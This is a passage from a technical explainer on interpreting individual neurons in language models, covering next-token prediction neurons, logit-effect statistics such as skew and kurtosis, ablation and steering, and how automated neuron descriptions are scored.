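This test can miss real prediction neurons. If the model predicts "Obama" after every "Barack", a neuron that predicts "Obama" will fire on every "Barack", including the ten followed by something else. In that case, holding the next token fixed and varying the current one works better. A neuron that predicts "Obama" should also fire on "President" or "Michelle" when the context makes "Obama" likely, while a neuron that only detects "Barack" stays at zero.

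Sometimes neither test will help. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. A capital letter usually follows a period, so the neuron's activations on ordinary prose would look much the same in either case. Text with unusual punctuation, such as abbreviations in the middle of a sentence, could help distinguish the two explanations.

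### Top examples and random text

Many methods use only a neuron's strongest activations, which makes an imprecise description hard to detect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of an image neuron that fires on pets. Recall is the share of firings that a description covers, so "animal" has perfect recall because every pet is an animal. The description "dog" has perfect precision, meaning the neuron fires on every input that matches it, even though the neuron also fires on cats.

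The same thing happens with tokens. If only an activation of 4 counts as a firing in the invented "an" example, three firings remain.

| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Next token is "a" or "an" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 8 |
| Next token is "an" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Current token is "picked" and next token is "an" | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

Someone who saw only the three firings could not tell that the first description is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes studies for this reason when they ask people to judge a description against only the strongest examples, which in effect measures only recall. It recommends using the correlation over all inputs instead. The variance test also needs all inputs, because all three firings have an activation of 4 and a sample of top examples would contain no variance to explain.

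Most neurons fire rarely, so a modest sample of random text may contain few firings or none. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 on this mixture for neurons in layer 10. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI's public data includes top examples, samples from several ranges of activation and a fully random sample for each neuron. Mixed samples are useful for finding a pattern, but they contain far more firings than ordinary text, so a share of variance measured on them does not apply to ordinary text.

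### Neurons with several patterns

A neuron can have a clear next-token pattern and still get a low score because it also does other things. One neuron that Foote and colleagues examined responded to variations on a Dutch phrase containing "betrokken", to the English "a fun, over the top", and to a Swedish phrase, so a description of any one of these would miss the others. Grouping by token can capture several patterns at once, but the total score does not show how many there are, or whether some concern the current token and others the next. To find out, one has to look at the groups with the highest averages and test them separately. For gated neurons, one also has to split the activations by sign.

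A vague description of a neuron is often a reason to score it against the next token. *NeuronScope* (2026), a paper on neurons with several meanings, quotes a description of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that activates on "is", "be" and "it". The description also mentions statements, instructions, explanations and possibly the passive voice. The neuron may really have several functions, or it may respond to grammar in a way that is hard to describe. But it could also be a next-token neuron, so the tokens that follow are worth checking.

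Even a high score on held-out text doesn't show whether the neuron makes the token it fires before more or less likely. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire far more often before a year but whose output weights make years less likely.

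## What do a neuron's output weights say about the tokens it predicts?

A researcher can use a neuron's output weights, w_out, to estimate which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, without running the model on any text. The researcher first computes the neuron's logit effect, W_U · w_out, which is a list with one number per token. They can then read the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers, or summarize the list in a few statistics and use those to search every neuron in the model.

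### Where the method comes from

The idea of reading single neurons this way comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Suppose a neuron with activation m and output weights v adds m × v to the residual stream x. Ignoring normalisation, the probability of a token w is then

p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m × (e_w · v))

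Here e_w is the token's unembedding vector. The product e_w · v, which Geva and colleagues call the static score, depends only on the weights. The activation m, which they call the dynamic coefficient, changes with the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. The weights alone therefore rank the tokens, and the input determines how strongly the neuron applies this ranking and with which sign.

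Geva and colleagues tested whether the rankings were meaningful by sampling ten random neurons per layer from two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens. The highest-scoring tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein", and those for another included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi".

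In GPT-2, the students found patterns that fitted 37% of the tokens, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. Whole layers were much harder to interpret: excluding common function words and punctuation, only 12% of the top tokens of GPT-2's full MLP outputs fitted a pattern. This is a good reason to look at neurons one at a time.

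The students saw the tokens without any context, and Geva and colleagues think the students missed patterns that require specialist knowledge. They also saw only the top of each list. A neuron that makes a coherent set of tokens less likely would have looked meaningless, because those tokens are at the bottom. Each neuron took 8.5 minutes on average, so reading all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium would take almost 14,000 hours.

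### Skew, kurtosis and variance

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the reading with statistics. They describe three kinds of neuron in GPT-2 medium that have distinctive logit effects:

- A prediction neuron raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. One example raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a set. One example lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis.
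- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary into two groups, raising one and lowering the other. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not, which shifts the prediction towards starting a new word.

To tell these apart automatically, we can treat the logit effect as a distribution of numbers z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and compute

skew = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³

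kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

The third power keeps each deviation's sign, so skew is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean and negative when they lie mostly below it. The fourth power removes the sign and gives extreme values much more weight. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Consider a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a neuron that raises two of them, "1987" and "1990", by 5 and leaves the rest at 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the two years lie 7 standard deviations above the mean and the other 98 tokens lie 1/7 of a standard deviation below it. This gives

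skew = 0.02 × 7³ − 0.98 × (1/7)³ ≈ 6.9

kurtosis = 0.02 × 7⁴ + 0.98 × (1/7)⁴ ≈ 48

If the neuron lowers the two years by 5 instead, the skew becomes −6.9 and the kurtosis stays at 48. So high kurtosis indicates a prediction neuron when the skew is positive and a suppression neuron when it is negative.

Suppose a neuron raises half the tokens by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. Every token is then one standard deviation from the mean, so the skew is 0 and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. Gurnee and colleagues detect partition neurons by their high variance. This neuron's variance is 1, about twice the year neuron's 0.49, although it moves no token by more than 1.

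High kurtosis shows that a few tokens have extreme logit effects, but not that those tokens have anything in common. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ran their automated tests on the logit effects, measuring how much of the variance across the vocabulary a label such as "is a year" explains. In the toy example, that label explains all of the variance.

There is some direct evidence that kurtosis and coherence go together. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) took neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This comparison is slightly circular, because the concept neurons were already known for their coherent top tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues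 also followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through training. The median kurtosis of its neurons started near that of a normal distribution and rose sharply early on, so the model learns this structure.

### The largest dot product

Neo and colleagues use a simpler score for neuron i:

s_i = max over all tokens t of (w_out · e_t)

A neuron's score is its highest congruence with any token. Scores were computed for GPT-2 Large, and the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers were kept. In the worked example, neuron 2918 of layer 31 is paired with " go".

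The table compares this score with the other statistics for six invented neurons in the 100-token vocabulary. Effects not listed are 0.

| Logit effect | Skew | Kurtosis | Variance | Largest dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at +5 | 6.9 | 48 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Two tokens at −5 | −6.9 | 48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| One token at +5, one at −5 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Ten tokens at +5 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 5 |
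| Half at +1, half at −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All tokens at +5 | undefined | undefined | 0 | 5 |

The largest dot product misses the suppression neuron. It also gives a full score to the last neuron, which doesn't affect the prediction because softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit rises by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues avoid the second problem by first centring the unembedding matrix, so that only differences between tokens count.

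The other statistics have weaknesses too. The neuron in the third row has a very high kurtosis, but its skew is 0, so skew does not identify it as a prediction or a suppression neuron. The neuron in the fourth row raises a clear set of tokens, but its kurtosis is below 10, so it would be excluded by the cut-off Gurnee and colleagues used when they compared the skews of high-kurtosis neurons. It also has a higher variance than the partition neuron, so variance alone does not identify partition neurons.

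Real logit effects also contain noise, which makes single tokens hard to detect with kurtosis. Suppose a neuron's effects on GPT-2's vocabulary follow a normal distribution, except for one token that lies ten standard deviations above the mean. The largest dot product would identify that token, but the kurtosis would be only about 3.2 because it is averaged over 50,257 tokens. With 100 such tokens, it would be about 16. Kurtosis is therefore better suited to finding neurons that act on a whole class of tokens, such as years, while Neo and colleagues' score is better suited to finding a neuron for one word.

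### From dot products to logits

Both approaches leave out part of the final layer normalisation. The normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the mean from the output weights in advance and describe how to fold learned scales into the weights that read the normalised vector. Both adjustments are the same for every input.

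The division is different because the standard deviation depends on everything in the residual stream at that position. If the standard deviation is 4, the toy neuron's +5 on "1987" becomes roughly +1.25. The division rescales all the neuron's effects equally, so it does not change the order of the tokens, the skew or the kurtosis. But the same activation can move a logit further at one position than at another.

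Geva and colleagues checked how much normalisation matters by applying it to GPT-2's output weight vectors before multiplying by the unembedding matrix. The lists of top 30 tokens with and without this step overlapped by 64.5% on average, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in either list. This means the two lists shared about 23 or 24 tokens. Normalisation should usually leave the main pattern in a list intact, but individual tokens near the top may drop out.

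Some neurons act mainly through normalisation. Neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model has the 15th-largest weight norm in the model, but its logit effect has the lowest variance of any neuron, so it appears to do almost nothing when judged by that effect alone. Gurnee and colleagues found that it is an entropy neuron, which uses the division step in normalisation to change how confident the prediction is.

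#### Dot product or cosine

When Gurnee and colleagues computed skew and kurtosis for whole models, they used the cosine similarity between w_out and each unembedding vector instead of the dot product. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The length of w_out is the same for every token, so dividing by it doesn't change the shape of the distribution, but dividing by the length of each token's vector does, because tokens with long vectors tend to have large dot products, positive or negative, with many neurons.

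Avrahamy and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this. Their method searches for directions with high kurtosis, and it kept returning "glitch tokens", which are vocabulary entries whose embeddings received too little training and have extreme lengths. They had to exclude a list of known ones. Miller and Neo's odd tokens, which ranked near the top for many neurons in GPT-2 Large, may be a related problem.

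Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but it doesn't help with a token whose vector points in a direction that many neurons share. It also differs from what the model computes, so a token can have a high cosine similarity with w_out even though its logit rises little, because its vector is short. Cosines are better for comparing the shapes of many neurons' logit effects, and dot products for calculating how far a particular logit moves.

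#### One matrix for reading and predicting

GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In these models, a neuron that writes in the direction of "apple" raises the logit of "apple", but it may also be adding to the representation of "apple" as the current token. The second interpretation is plausible for neurons in the first layers, many of which respond to a single current token.

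Gurnee and colleagues checked whether their results depended on GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix by repeating the analysis on five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has separate matrices, and the results were largely the same, so sharing a matrix probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, though any single early neuron in GPT-2 remains ambiguous. The distinction also matters for Neo and colleagues' score, which defines e_t as the token's embedding. In models like Pythia, only the unembedding vector gives the direct effect on the logit.

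### When the activation is negative

When a neuron's activation is negative, it raises the logits of the tokens ranked lowest in its logit effect. This matters little in GPT-2, although Geva and colleagues found some negative activations among the ten largest contributions to a layer's output. It matters much more for gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

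Avrahamy and colleagues analyse one such neuron, number 9005 in layer 18 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Its activation is positive on code with comparison operators and on formal text about plus and minus signs, where it promotes "negative", "positive" and dashes. On sentences like one containing "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is about −4.5, and it promotes "until", "wait" and "wasn't". Someone who read only the tokens at the top of its logit effect would miss the second function. For gated neurons, skew alone can't distinguish prediction from suppression. The toy neuron with a skew of 6.9 would predict years when its activation is positive and suppress them when it is negative.

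The sign also matters for interpreting a study of Llama 3.1 8B by Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*. Davies applied the unembedding matrix, also called the LM-head, to each neuron's up-projection weights. These are the weights called w_in in the gated formula, so the result shows which tokens the neuron's input weights resemble and is not a logit effect. The procedure is very fast and took less than 8 seconds on one graphics card for all 458,752 neurons:

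1. Multiply the unembedding matrix by w_in and apply softmax to get token probabilities.
2. Divide the probability of the token of interest by the average of the neuron's 100 highest probabilities.
3. Look for the neurons where this ratio is unusually high.

For "dog", the ratio peaked at neuron 1442 of layer 26, which also scored highly for "puppy" and words for dogs in other languages. For "California", it peaked at neuron 313 of layer 32, the last layer. That neuron also responded to "Sacramento" and "LA".

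Davies then clamped these neurons to fixed values between −500 and 500. After "My favourite animal is", strong positive values of the first neuron raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9, and strong negative values reduced it to zero. The second neuron worked in the opposite direction, and a strong negative value was needed to raise the probability of "California" to about 1 after "I live in".

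A gated neuron can easily behave this way, though Davies calls the result curious. The clamped value is multiplied by the gate and then by the output weights, and the study didn't decode either. The output weights may well point away from "California". In another neuron, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the gate and input weights both match words like "ride" and "riding", while the output weights suppress those words and promote "mother" and "father", according to Avrahamy and colleagues. Decoding the input weights can therefore locate a neuron related to a word, but the output weights are needed to tell whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the word.

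Davies also compared the base model with its instruction-tuned version. The top token for the input weights was the same in 75.4% of neurons, so most labels of this kind would carry over. Rarer concepts were harder to find. For example, a search for "Dumbledore" found a more general neuron for "wizard", and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but not about Dumbledore.

### Several meanings in one vector

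The scores so far work best when a neuron acts on one set of tokens. If it acts on several, they compete for places at the top of the list. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, tries to separate them using the weights alone:

1. Start with a weight vector w and search for a reflection that turns it into a vector v of the same length. The search minimises −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards v for having a high kurtosis over the vocabulary, the rest penalises it for pointing away from w, and λ sets the balance. Kurtosis here is the usual value minus 3.
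2. Save v as a "vocabulary channel".
3. Mask the tokens that stand out in v, so that the next search has to find something else, and repeat. They ran 50 searches per vector.

They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the gate weights, a language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the matching sentences. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% passed, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE features matched to the same weights and 17% to 25% for the random baseline.

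One experiment tested the output weights by inserting w_out into a prompt designed to make the model name what a vector encodes. Removing one channel from w_out beforehand made the model produce that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though this varied widely. The channels can therefore be removed largely independently.

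For the methods above, the most relevant result is Avrahamy and colleagues' comparison of ROTATE with plain lists of top tokens. They repeatedly took the top 50 tokens from the unmodified gate weights of 20 neurons and treated each batch as a channel. Only 10% of these channels passed the sentence test, compared with 46% to 47% for ROTATE on the same layers. A list of top tokens can evidently be a poor description of what makes a neuron fire.

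The ordinary logit effect remains a valid measure of what the neuron writes, because a neuron that fires adds all of w_out to the residual stream, including whatever cancels a given channel's effect on a token. In another sample of 20 neurons, the top tokens of ROTATE's channels had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the original gate-weight list, close to the middle. If the same holds for output weights, the neuron hardly changes the logits of most of these tokens directly. The channels could still matter, because later layers may use parts of the vector that the unembedding matrix does not.

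### Other neurons and later layers

A neuron rarely fires alone, and the prediction depends on the sum of many effects on the logits. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used activations to find groups of neurons that fire together. In GPT-2 Large, they found a core group shared by all the days of the week and smaller groups exclusive to each day. They amplified each group after the words "I think that" and measured how the logits changed.

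The core group raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0, with "Sunday" gaining the least. Sunday's exclusive neurons raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six days by 0.4 to 2.0. If the two effects added up, "Sunday" would gain 7.3, well ahead of "Monday" at 5.4. The exclusive neurons' role is to pick out one day from a set that other neurons have raised. Because they lower most of the day names, someone who examined them in isolation could mistake them for suppression neurons.

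Shafran and colleagues measured these changes in the model's output, so the measurements include anything later layers did in response. The logit effect leaves that out, but some neurons act mainly through later layers. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 3594 in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium acts on an attention head in the next layer. When the neuron fires, the head attends more to the first token of the text, which carries almost no information for the head, so the head contributes less to the residual stream. Multiplying this neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix would still produce a ranked list of tokens, but we couldn't tell from the list that the neuron reduces the head's contribution.

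## Does activating the neuron change the output as its description says?

A neuron's activations show when it fires, and its output weights show what it adds to the residual stream, but neither shows how much the output depends on that neuron. A neuron might fire before "an" and promote "an" while a hundred other neurons do the same, so removing it would hardly change the prediction. A later neuron might also cancel what it adds. To measure a neuron's effect, researchers have to change its activation and see how the output changes.

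### Descriptions of the input

Most written descriptions of neurons don't mention the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines the goal of such a description as approximating the function that turns an input into an activation. A description could do this perfectly without telling the reader how the neuron affects the output when it fires.

GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were of this type, and they scored lower for neurons in later layers. Bills and colleagues add that the method works poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Next-token neurons in late layers could explain the lower scores, but so could neurons that respond to more complicated contexts.

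Bills and colleagues did propose a score based on intervention, which Atkinson and Feucht set out in their notes:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

To get D(simulated), the researcher replaces the neuron's activations with those the simulator predicted from the description, then measures how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. D(mean) is the same measurement with the neuron fixed at its average activation. If the average moves the output by 0.010 and the simulated activations move it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Calculating the score took a lot of computing power, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

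Even the ablation score tests only how well a description predicts the neuron's activations. An error in a predicted activation lowers the score more if it changes the output more, but a description of what activates the "an" neuron could score 1 without mentioning that the neuron makes "an" more likely.

### Testing the best-scoring descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored highest (at least 0.8). To check whether each neuron fired where its description said it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the description.

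On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. So the neurons did not fire on about a third of the text that matched their descriptions, and half of their firings were on text that did not match. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence, but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

A description with such errors can still get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5 if the test sentences contain the two years equally often. But the simulation score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random ones does, so the description would usually get a perfect score.

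Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. They used activation patching on tasks that depend on the concept and that the model always gets right. In their example, they replace a neuron's activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model's answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

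Huang and colleagues patched growing shares of the neurons on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They chose the neurons at random, by the score of a matching GPT-4 description, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept's tokens. Choosing by description worked about as well as choosing at random, except on numbers, where it did better but still far worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, patching the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best produced 80% of the effect of patching them all. The descriptions were therefore a poor way to find the neurons that had a causal role.

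Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer. This is compatible with the patching result for the "an" neuron, because the two studies used different measures of success. Miller and Neo measured how far the logits moved, and a patch that recovers half of the logit difference may leave the answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons carry the concepts that make them fire. A next-token neuron labeled "verbs" would fail a test on verb tense even if it had a strong effect on some other token.

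### Ablation, clamping and steering

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution. Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average. The two have similar effects for a neuron whose activation is nearly always close to zero. But the gated "again" neuron in OLMo-7B suppresses "again" on most tokens, so zero ablation would remove that suppression.

Clamping fixes the activation at a chosen value, often a high one. Steering means pushing the model's output towards a concept, and researchers often do it by clamping or by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of AI assistants, adds

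α × m × d

at every token position. Here d is the feature's direction, m is its highest activation in a corpus, and α is either 2 or −2. The model writes 36 texts with the feature amplified and 36 with it suppressed. The paper's reason for steering is that statistics from a corpus can identify only correlates of a feature.

Ablation and steering can give different results. Ablating the "an" neuron on text where it fires would measure how much it contributes there, while steering with it on unrelated text would measure what effect it can have when artificially activated. Steering with a neuron might readily change the output even if the neuron makes little difference in ordinary use, because the model already has enough other evidence for the token. Steering can also push an activation far beyond its natural range, so an effect may appear only at strengths the neuron never otherwise reaches.

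The apparent size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the logit of "an" by 1. If the probability of "an" was 50%, it falls to about 27%. If it was 99%, it falls only to about 97%. The neuron contributes the same amount to the logit in both cases, but someone looking at probabilities alone would conclude that it mattered only in the first.

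### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a neuron is what its contribution does to the logits when all later components keep their original outputs. The logit effect estimates this from the weights. The total effect also includes what later layers do in response. Ignoring the final normalisation,

total effect = direct effect + changes in what later components add

Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit of "an", and a neuron in a later layer detects the signal for "an" and subtracts 1.5 when it is present. If a researcher ablates the first neuron, the logit loses the 2 but regains 1.5 because the later neuron stops subtracting. The total effect is a drop of only 0.5, whereas someone who looked only at the first neuron's output weights would expect a drop of 2.

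This is an example of compensation, in which later components make up for part of what ablation removes. A normally inactive neuron can also compensate by firing when the signal becomes too weak. Normalisation can compensate as well. If ablation reduces the standard deviation of the residual stream from 4 to 3.8, everything that remains in the stream is about 5% larger after normalisation.

Redundancy can hide a neuron's contribution even when no other component changes. If five other neurons also promote "an", together they may keep it the most likely token after the neuron is ablated. This happened with Shilov and colleagues' six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, where the other five made up for the loss of the strongest. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. Ablating several neurons together, or freezing the later layers, can help show why the effect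 was small.

Indirect effects can also be larger than direct ones, as with Hanna and Ameisen's features for a planned noun. A neuron's direct and total effects should be close in the last layer and can differ more the earlier the layer.

### Three ways to write a description

Descriptions based on a neuron's effects may predict those effects better than descriptions based on its triggers. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of information for a description:

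- **Activating examples.** The describing model sees text on which the neuron or feature fires strongly, as in Bills and colleagues' method.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The describing model sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the logit effect, after normalisation. This takes one matrix multiplication.
- **Token change.** The researchers run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, with and without the feature clamped to a high value. The describing model sees the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

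Vocabulary projection estimates the neuron's direct effect on the output, while token change measures its total effect. Both use the whole vocabulary, so they can reveal effects on tokens that never appear in the text that activates the neuron.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each description with two tests. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average peak activation is higher on the first five.

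In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at each of four strengths, which produces 12 texts. The researchers do the same for two random features, choosing the strengths so that each feature changes the next-token probabilities by a similar amount. A language model then reads the description and all three sets of texts, and picks the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be right one third of the time. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a very similar test, and instructs its judge to look for the description's words or themes in the texts.

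The table gives the pass rates in percent, with the input test before the slash and the output test after it. For the last two rows, the researchers either gave the describing model all three kinds of raw data at once or joined the three finished descriptions.

| Source of description | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
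| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, raw data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Activating examples beat the two output-based methods on the input test in every column. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the reverse holds on the output test for all models and feature types, but for Llama's SAE features, activating examples scored 71.8%, well above vocabulary projection and level with token change. The margins they mention, of up to 15 to 30 points, occur only on the input test. On the output test, the biggest advantage over activating examples is about 9 points.

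That advantage was for neurons, where descriptions from activating examples were barely better than guessing. If the judge either recognises the right set of texts or guesses, the 36.9% pass rate for descriptions from activating examples means that it recognised the set for about 5% of neurons, and the 45.8% pass rate for vocabulary projection means about 19%. Vocabulary projection is therefore much better in relative terms, but the judge still could not match its descriptions to the output for most neurons.

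Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that individual MLP features are hard to steer because each MLP layer makes only gradual changes to the residual stream. They also call the output test noisy. They did not distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and concepts it suppresses, so if clamping a neuron makes certain words rarer, a judge looking for those words may well pick the wrong set.

Better input descriptions did only slightly better on the output test. For Llama's neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested descriptions that another group had selected for their simulation scores. These passed the input test 89.8% of the time but the output test only 39%.

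Pass rates on the input test are hard to compare between neurons and SAE features. Most SAE features are exactly zero on most text, and a description fails if its feature stays at zero on all ten sentences. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so one set of sentences will nearly always have a higher average than the other, and an unrelated description should pass about half the time. The 85.6% for neurons is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the 30.3% for Llama's SAE features.

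Combining the three sources usually helped. For SAE features in Gemma's residual stream, the raw-data combination beat the best single method by 10 points on the input test and 8 on the output test. Neurons were again the exception: vocabulary projection alone did slightly better on the output test than either combination, though its lead over the joined descriptions is within the margin of error.

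### How often the two sides agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also took 100 of Gemma's SAE features, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream, and compared by hand each feature's description from activating examples with its description from vocabulary projection. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | From activating examples | From vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|---|
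| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling | Genres of storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations or events | Self-reflection and purpose |

In a composition, the two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make more sense together. For example, one feature fired mainly on text about competition in business and finance and promoted the concept of war, which suggests that it is a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the activating text would probably call it a business feature. Similarly, the feature that fires on political milestones and promotes days and months may help predict a date, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did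 not test this.

In an abstraction, the promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating text. Only 13% of the pairs had no clear relation. But the comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, which probably made agreement look more common than it is.

Output descriptions can also help find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of Gemma's "dead" SAE features, for which Neuronpedia listed no activating text. They wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses, or combined those tokens at random. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was a single one of these tokens, placed after the marker that opens a text. Many of the residual-stream features therefore respond to the tokens in their output descriptions.

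### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored SAE features in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One score measures the overlap between the tokens that trigger a feature and the tokens it promotes, and the other measures the feature's effect on the output. For each feature, they first applied the logit lens to its direction and kept the top 20 tokens, which we call L.

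For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly. From each sentence, they take the token with the highest activation. These tokens form T, and the score is the share of them that also appear in L:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large boost to the feature, equal to ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt. In each run, they find the token from L that the model ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

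P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(with boost) − P(without boost)

The rank makes little difference in practice. A token with a probability of 1% cannot rank lower than 100th, so with Gemma's 256,000 tokens, its rank reduces P by less than 0.05%. The output score is therefore almost exactly the probability the boost adds to the best-placed token on the list. A single strongly promoted token is enough for a high score, whatever the other 19 are.

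Arad and colleagues illustrate the scores with two features from Gemma 2 2B. Feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on "primary", and its top logit-lens tokens are forms of the same word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Feature 8827 in layer 22, whose top tokens are forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Arad and colleagues steered with both features after the words "She saw a". At a suitable strength, the "hair" feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At high strength, the model repeated "hair". The "primary" feature had no clear effect until the strength was very high, when the model began to repeat "school".

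The "primary" feature affects the output. The model behaves as if it had just read "primary" and continues with "school". The output score misses this because "school" is not among the feature's top logit-lens tokens. The feature is at layer 8, so many later layers can still transform its contribution. The feature's direction may also represent "primary" as the current token, because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

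Both scores depend on the logit-lens list, which limits what a low score can show. A low input score means that a feature does not promote the tokens that activate it, but the feature may still respond to the input. For example, a feature that fires on every "Barack" and promotes only "Obama" would have an input score of 0, even though the current token fully determines its activation. The "hair" feature must have triggers too, and its input score shows only that they are not the words it promotes. A low output score shows only that boosting the feature does not make its top logit-lens tokens more likely.

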